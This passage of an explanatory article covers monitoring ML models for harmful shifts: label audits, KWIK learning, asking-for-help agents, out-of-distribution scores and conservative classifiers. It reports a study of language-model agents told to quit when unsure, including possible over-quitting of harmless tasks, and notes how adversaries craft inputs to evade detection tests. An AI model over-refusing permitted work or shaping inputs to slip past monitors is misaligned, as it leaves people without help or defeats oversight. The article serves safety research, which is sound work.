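| Chance, at a fixed rate | 82,920 | 195,950 | – | – |

The input trigger was much faster in South Dakota but nearly useless when only the labels changed. The combined rule was about as fast as the input trigger in South Dakota, but took roughly twice as long as the past-label rule when only the labels changed. In six harmful shifts from two prediction tasks, the best of three designs based on past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger.

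The theorem accounts for only a small part of this gap. In a simulation with a 1% budget, the best past-label rule needed about 3,300 more inputs than the input trigger, while the theorem guarantees a difference of only about 100. The past-label rules may pause several times after a harmful change before they detect it. A better rule might avoid much of this delay, and Cao leaves open how close any rule can get to the lower bound. Cao also chose the harmful states partly because their inputs had clearly shifted, which favours the input trigger.

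The input trigger requests a very large number of labels after a benign shift. In DC, it requested more than 99.7% of the labels for the rest of the experiment, although its nominal budget was at most 1%. It had almost the same problem in Alaska with a model that predicts travel times. The budget limits labelling only while the inputs resemble California's, and there is no other limit.

Cao reduced this cost by making the new inputs the monitor's reference once the labels showed an acceptable error rate. The monitor then requested about 2% of the labels in DC over the whole period, and less than 1% in the second half. This automates steps 3 and 6 of the protocol, but Cao tested it only on the income data. A fixed audit size, as in step 2, would also prevent unlimited labelling.

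These results come from a single-author preprint. Cao discloses using language models to develop ideas for proofs and to write the code that calibrates label budgets and detection thresholds. Cao also reports verifying every step of the proofs.

### Random audits on a schedule

In Cao's table, random labelling was slow, but it needed about as many labels as a monitor that labelled everyone in South Dakota. With a 1% budget, random labelling used about 830 labels across 82,920 people, while the monitor needed about 880. Random labelling took much longer because its labelling rate never increased. A hospital with 100 scans a day would have its answer after more than two years at one label a day, and after about two weeks at 60 a day.

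The simplest alternative to the two-stage protocol is to skip the input test and audit a random sample every week. The next table compares the two for the invented example, where the error rate is 15% in the ten harmful weeks.

| | Labels in 100 weeks | Harmful weeks confirmed if the scans change | Harmful weeks confirmed if only the diagnoses change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 labels after each input alarm | About 9,750 | 7.2 of 10 | 0.4 of 10 |
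| 250 labels every week | 25,000 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 98 labels every week | 9,800 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With the same number of labels, the input test helps if it can reliably detect harmful shifts and does great damage if it can't. The comparison also depends on how long shifts last. If a harmful shift lasts for months, the hospital can combine the weekly samples, and 98 labels a week add up to 250 in less than three weeks. It could instead label 250 randomly chosen cases every quarter. That takes 1,000 labels a year, compared with about 5,000 for an audit after every alarm, but a shift could go unnoticed for up to three months.

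A hospital with the resources should therefore run a small random audit on a schedule and add a larger one after an input alarm. The scheduled audit can detect changes that don't affect the scans, and it shows how often harmful shifts occur without an alarm. Cao's experiments support this arrangement, since the combined rule lost little speed in South Dakota and still worked when only the labels changed.

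Choosing the audited cases by predicted risk, then reweighting them, is not a safe shortcut. Cao tried this with a model that predicted which people the income model would get wrong. With a 0.5% budget, it raised no alarm in any of 500 runs in South Dakota. It underestimated the error rates in the new states, and the very small selection probabilities forced the test to bet cautiously. (Random labelling with a similar correction was also slow, so the choice of cases explains only part of the failure.)

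### When the labels are wrong or late

All these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the classifier errs on 10% of scans, and the radiologists err on 5%, independently of the classifier. The two will disagree on

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 14\%$$

of scans. A 250-label audit would then conclude that the error rate is above 10% about two times in three, although it is exactly 10%. Labelling more scans makes this worse, because the audit becomes more certain about the wrong number.

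The same problem arises in Cao's experiment with unchanged inputs. Swapping right and wrong for 15% of the model's results has exactly the same effect as labellers making independent mistakes in 15% of cases, so a monitor cannot use these results to distinguish a change in the correct answers from labellers becoming careless.

The simplest precaution is to produce the old and new labels the same way. If the first hospital's labels came from biopsies and the second's come from radiologists reading the scans, part of any difference in the error rate may come from the labeling method. The radiologists could also label some of the first hospital's scans to measure how often they disagree with the biopsies.

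Two radiologists can also label each scan independently, with a third deciding when they disagree. If each of the three errs on 5% of scans and their errors are independent, the final label is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and the apparent error rate in the example falls from 14% to 10.6%. This takes slightly more than twice as many readings as using one radiologist. The improvement will be smaller in practice, because a scan that is difficult for one radiologist is often difficult for the others.

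Labellers who see the classifier's answer can make the opposite mistake. If they accept a third of its wrong answers, an error rate of 15% looks like 10%, and the audit has almost no chance of detecting the rise. The radiologists in step 2 therefore work without seeing the classifier's answers.

Late labels bias the estimated error rate when easy cases get their labels first. Suppose 150 of the 250 audited scans have a diagnosis within a week, and the classifier errs on 5% of them. The other 100 patients need further tests, and the classifier errs on 30% of their scans. The error rate across all 250 scans is 15%, but the estimate after a week is 5%. The hospital should fix the list of scans at the start and wait for every diagnosis, or at least treat the missing ones as unknown.

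It also has to get labels for scans that the classifier called benign. If only patients with a suspicious result have a biopsy, the biopsies will never reveal the cancers that the classifier missed. For those scans, the hospital may need a second reading now and a follow-up examination months later. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* includes label delay in its simulations, because no system can calculate a loss before the label arrives. Cao's delays don't include the wait for labels, so a hospital that waits three weeks for a diagnosis would have to add three weeks to each delay.

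## What can a test on batches of inputs not catch in time?

A test on batches of inputs can't prevent harm from rare inputs, because it has to collect many inputs before it can raise an alarm. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose doses of a drug, and one patient in 10,000 has a genetic condition that makes the usual dose fatal. Nobody in the training data had this condition. The model could give the first such patient a fatal dose before the test has seen enough of these patients to raise an alarm.

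Even the best possible domain classifier would be only 50.005% accurate on balanced samples of old and new patients, so $\varepsilon = 0.00005$. By the sample-size formula, the accuracy test then needs about 620 million held-out records for 80% power. Half of these would come from new patients, about 31,000 of whom would have the condition.

The test needs so many records because it averages over the batch. In a batch of 1,000 patients, there is a 90% chance that nobody has the condition. If one patient does, that record can change the domain classifier's accuracy on 1,000 held-out records by only 0.1 percentage points, while random variation typically changes it by about 1.6 points.

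A more efficient test would still come too late. Counting how often the domain classifier labels a record "new", instead of measuring its accuracy, reduces the number of records needed to about 134,000. By then, about seven patients with the condition would have received the usual dose. A rule that checks for this condition would flag the first such patient, but that patient would still be harmed if the hospital checks records only after the dose is given.

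An alarm after the first failure is useful if people can tolerate single failures, as they might when radiologists read every scan anyway, but it comes too late if that failure is a fatal dose. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, and point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful.

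### Asking before acting

The hospital doesn't need a batch to apply the rule about the genetic condition. It could check each record before giving the dose and consult a doctor when the rule detects the condition. Several methods are meant to check individual inputs in this way even when nobody knows the danger in advance.

| Method | Main assumption | Number of questions | Weakness with many features |
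|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows" | The correct rule is among the learner's candidates and does not change | At most a fixed number | That number can grow exponentially |
| Distance from earlier questions | What is safe for one input is nearly as safe for similar ones | A share of inputs that eventually falls to zero | The share falls extremely slowly |
| Inductive ambiguity | The candidates include the concept that people meant | No general limit | Too many candidates fit the data, so most inputs are ambiguous |
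| Conservative classifier | The system can predict how likely each input is | Depends on the size of the shift | The probabilities are hard to estimate |
| Out-of-distribution score | Dangerous inputs look unusual | The user sets the rate for ordinary inputs | Noise in ordinary features hides an unusual one |

In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework, a learner receives inputs one at a time and either answers or says "I don't know". After saying "I don't know", it observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) count a run as a failure if any answer is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The probability of failure must be at most $\delta$, and the number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit.

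When the set $H$ of candidate rules is finite and the labels have no noise, a simple algorithm achieves this. If all the remaining candidates agree on an input, the learner outputs their prediction. If they disagree, it requests a label and discards every candidate that was wrong. Each request removes at least one candidate, so the learner makes at most $|H| - 1$ requests.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. The learner has to predict whether tonight's group will fight. With 20 customers, about a million groups are possible, but there are only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 questions are enough.

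Larger sets of candidate policies are a problem because the KWIK limit on questions grows with the number of policies. For a million policies, the limit is 999,999 questions, whereas the finite-class bound in *Structural Risk Minimization* depends on $\ln|H|$, which is about 14. Suppose a patient record has 20 yes-or-no features, and exactly one of the roughly one million possible patterns is dangerous. Each "safe" answer rules out one pattern, so the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes this worst case as effectively a brute-force search.

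A learner that always guessed "safe" until proved wrong would make only one mistake in this example, the fatal dose. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case where a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a question carries a finite one. It also cites a relaxed version of KWIK that permits a fixed number of mistakes.

Noise also increases the number of questions. If the correct answer is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $d$ questions are enough without noise. With noise, the known limit is on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, which is ten billion for 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

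The guarantee also requires the correct rule to be in $H$. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed this assumption in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* and found that learning can become much slower, even for simple problems. The framework also assumes that the correct rule stays fixed, so a change such as new criteria for a diagnosis would break the guarantee.

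### How often must a learner ask to avoid catastrophe?

Plaut and colleagues replace the KWIK limit on single errors with a limit on the total risk of catastrophe. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. *Regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

The paper first proves that if the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help falls to zero over time, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into more sections than the agent has questions and makes the correct action in each section independent of the others, so the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate.

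The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The agent then follows candidate policies that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor about a few inputs at random, and about any input that is too far from every input it has already asked about where the mentor took the proposed action. With two actions, $n$ features and $T$ inputs, the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, apart from other factors.

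For a million inputs, that expression is 100,000 with one feature, about 720,000 with ten and 966,000 with a hundred. These are upper limits, so an agent might need fewer questions in practice. But with a hundred features, an agent could ask about nearly every input and still be within the theorem's limit.

### When several concepts fit the data

A learner can also ask for a label when its training data fit more than one concept. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article about how AI systems learn concepts, gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are labeled as members of a set and 4, 14 and 28 as non-members. These labels fit "odd numbers", "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "prime numbers between 3 and 19". A learner that considers only these three concepts can classify 7 without asking, because all three include it. It should ask about 9 and 21, since some of the concepts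 include them and others don't.

The concept "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" also fits the data. If the learner considers this concept too, it has to ask about 7. If it considers every set of numbers that fits, it has to ask about every new number. With thousands of features, even more concepts fit the data, so a useful learner has to exclude most of them without excluding the right one.

Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. They retell a parable about a network trained to distinguish American from Soviet tanks. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise only brightness. A system that considered both tank type and brightness would request a label for a bright photograph of an American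 tank, but a system that lacked one of these concepts wouldn't detect the ambiguity.

KWIK is one way to formalise this, but it has efficient algorithms only for simple classes. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) gives small finite sets and linear rules with few features as examples. Rejectron, the algorithm for PQ learning, also searches for disagreement, but it needs a batch of new inputs.

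### Scoring how unusual an input is

An *out-of-distribution score* measures how different an input is from the training data. The analyst sets a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the scores on held-out old records, and any new record that scores higher goes to a doctor. The doctor then reviews about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary patients' records, which may be worthwhile to find the one patient with the dangerous condition.

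The features used in the score determine whether it detects that patient. Suppose the score is the squared distance from the average old record, and all features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The dangerous condition moves one feature by 10 standard deviations, which adds about 100 to the score.

| | 100 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of ordinary patients | 100 | 10,000 |
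| Standard deviation of their scores | 14 | 141 |
| Chance that the dangerous record exceeds the threshold | Over 99% | About 5% |

Batch tests also lose power as the number of features grows, but they can compensate by averaging over more inputs. A method that has to judge one patient before treatment can't average, so it needs a representation in which the dangerous condition stands out. It's hard to choose that representation without knowing what the condition is.

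Another approach is to train the classifier to treat most possible inputs as unknown. *Ambiguity Detection*, a forum post, proposes penalising the classifier for the share of the input space that it assigns to known classes. Calculating that share is impractical for images. There are about $10^{96,000}$ possible 200-by-200-pixel greyscale images with 256 shades, and according to the post, random samples from such a space would not be very informative.

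*Conformal prediction* lists all the plausible answers for each input, so a system can ask a human when the list has several answers. If the cases are exchangeable, the lists contain the correct answer, say, 95% of the time. Taylor et al. consider this insufficient when even one error could be very harmful. A system could meet the 95% target while failing for every patient with a condition that affects only 0.01% of patients.

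### Ordinary inputs in unusual proportions

Batch tests can detect changes that most of these methods miss. At the third hospital in the earlier example, 80% of scans showed dense tissue instead of 50%, which raised the error rate without making any single scan unusual. An out-of-distribution score would give no basis for flagging the extra dense scans, but the accuracy test would need only about 70 held-out scans to detect the change.

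A change in proportions matters here because the classifier gets 16% of dense scans wrong. It wouldn't matter if the classifier were right about every scan it answered, as KWIK requires.

*Conservative classifiers* can respond to such changes. Taylor's forum post *Conservative classifiers* assumes that a system has low expected cost on the training distribution and can predict the distribution of the next input. It uses the classifier on input $x$ with probability

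$$\pi(x) = \min\left\{1,\ d\,\frac{p_{train}(x)}{p_{test}(x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise asks a human. Whatever the unknown cost of each possible mistake, the expected cost from using the classifier is then at most $d$ times the limit on its training cost.

With $d = 1$, the system uses the classifier on all fatty scans and on 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of dense ones. Out of 1,000 scans, 300 go to a radiologist. The classifier averages 88 mistakes on the other 700, fewer than the 100 it would make on 1,000 scans at the first hospital. The 30% sent to the radiologist equals the total variation distance between the two hospitals' scan distributions.

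This depends on an accurate prediction of the new distribution. If the system predicts that the rare genetic condition is no more common than in the training data, the ratio does not trigger a request for a human label. Dates in the records cause the opposite problem, as they can for a domain classifier, and trigger a request almost every time. Taylor also finds it "somewhat worrying" that the rule sometimes uses the classifier even on inputs that look suspicious.

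### Agents that stop when they are unsure

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of caution in language-model agents, which can take actions with software tools. They gave 12 models 144 tasks whose instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without making clear which Alice Smith. Another language model simulated the tools and created situations in which the agent was likely to fail.

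Each model worked with three prompts. The baseline did not mention quitting, the second said that the agent could quit at any time, and the third said that it *must* quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the baseline with the third prompt for five of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit with the third prompt |
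|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the third prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The models differed greatly in how they responded to the same instruction, and some hardly responded at all.

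These results are weak evidence of how many questions such an agent would ask in ordinary use. Every task was deliberately ambiguous and risky, so quitting was often sensible. The experiment doesn't show how often the agents would abandon a clear and harmless task. It also ended each task when the agent quit, so no human supplied the missing information.

This kind of caution relies on a model's ability to judge what it can do. According to *KnowRL* (2025), even the best language models misjudge their own competence in more than one case in five. The paper's training method has a model propose tasks it considers feasible or infeasible, then rewards judgements that are consistent with each other. This could make the judgements more stable, but consistent judgements can still be wrong.

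### Inputs chosen to look normal

Some people send inputs designed to avoid detection. Taylor et al. give the example of spammers who change their messages in response to spam filters. Someone who knows which numbers a significance test compares can choose inputs that leave the distribution of those numbers unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues think undetectable shifts hardly ever arise, but they explicitly exclude this case. An attacker can also send too few harmful inputs for a test on the whole batch to detect.

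Confidence scores on individual inputs can also mislead. MIRI describes a classifier that correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers made a tiny change to the image, it identified the animal as a gibbon with 99% confidence. A rule that sends low-confidence inputs to human labelers might have sent the original photograph but not the altered one.

KWIK is more robust in this respect. Li and colleagues let an adversary choose every input, although *Ambiguity Detection* claims that KWIK assumes independent draws from one distribution. The limit on questions still holds, as does the accuracy guarantee if the correct rule is among the candidates. But the adversary can choose inputs that make the learner ask as many questions as possible.

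Random inspection helps because it doesn't depend on what an input looks like. If people inspect a random 1% of inputs, they have a 63% chance of inspecting at least one of 100 harmful inputs sent by the same person. But each harmful input still has a 99% chance of going uninspected.

### Systems that change their own inputs

An agent's actions affect what it observes next. If it opens the wrong folder, its next 200 observations may all be files from that folder. Testing them as 200 independent inputs is the same mistake as treating many scans of one patient as scans of different patients. The agent may also take a harmful action before it makes the observations that would reveal it.

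Conversely, an agent's habits can keep its inputs the same and hide an error. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly travels through a network and aims to take the lowest-cost route. It first takes a route that costs 13 and uses the result to estimate the cost of the others. It estimates 14 for a route that really costs 12, so it never tries that route or corrects the estimate. A batch test would detect no shift, because the agent's inputs don't change. A KWIK learner would signal that it can't yet calculate the cost of the other route.

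KWIK's guarantees, unlike Taylor's analysis of conservative classifiers, cover inputs that depend on the learner's own behaviour. Li and colleagues designed KWIK partly for this purpose. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the work of Plaut and colleagues to agents whose actions can permanently change their situation. The agent follows its usual algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, its average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

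Keeping to familiar actions may also limit how much an agent can change its surroundings. *Open-Category Classification*, a later version of *Ambiguity Detection*, suggests that a sufficiently conservative system might keep choosing options similar to ones people have already approved, even when many new ones appear.

### Using a batch test and individual checks together

The hospital can use both kinds of method for its dosing model.

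1. **Check each patient first.** An out-of-distribution score or a disagreement between models sends unusual records to a doctor before anyone gives the dose.
2. **Run the batch test on all records.** This includes the records that went to a doctor. Leaving them out could remove the evidence of a shift.
3. **Monitor the share of questions.** If the score normally flags 1% of patients, 20 questions in 1,000 patients is twice the expected number, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.003.
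4. **Audit a random sample of the other patients.** The doctors' answers in step 1 come only from unusual cases.
5. **Ask more often after an alarm.** If the hospital treats 100 patients a day, raising the share of questions from 1% to 10% means ten questions a day instead of one. The hospital can keep the higher rate until it finishes the audit.

The batch can also improve the checks on individual inputs, because it provides an estimate of the new distribution, which a conservative classifier needs to decide when to request a human label.

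The dosing model is still unsafe if the individual checks are unreliable. Suppose they detect the dangerous condition in 90% of the patients who have it. The model then gives a fatal dose to one patient in 100,000, or about one every three years at 100 patients a day. The batch test has almost no chance of detecting such a rare condition beforehand. If the hospital can't accept that risk, a doctor or pharmacist has to check every dose.
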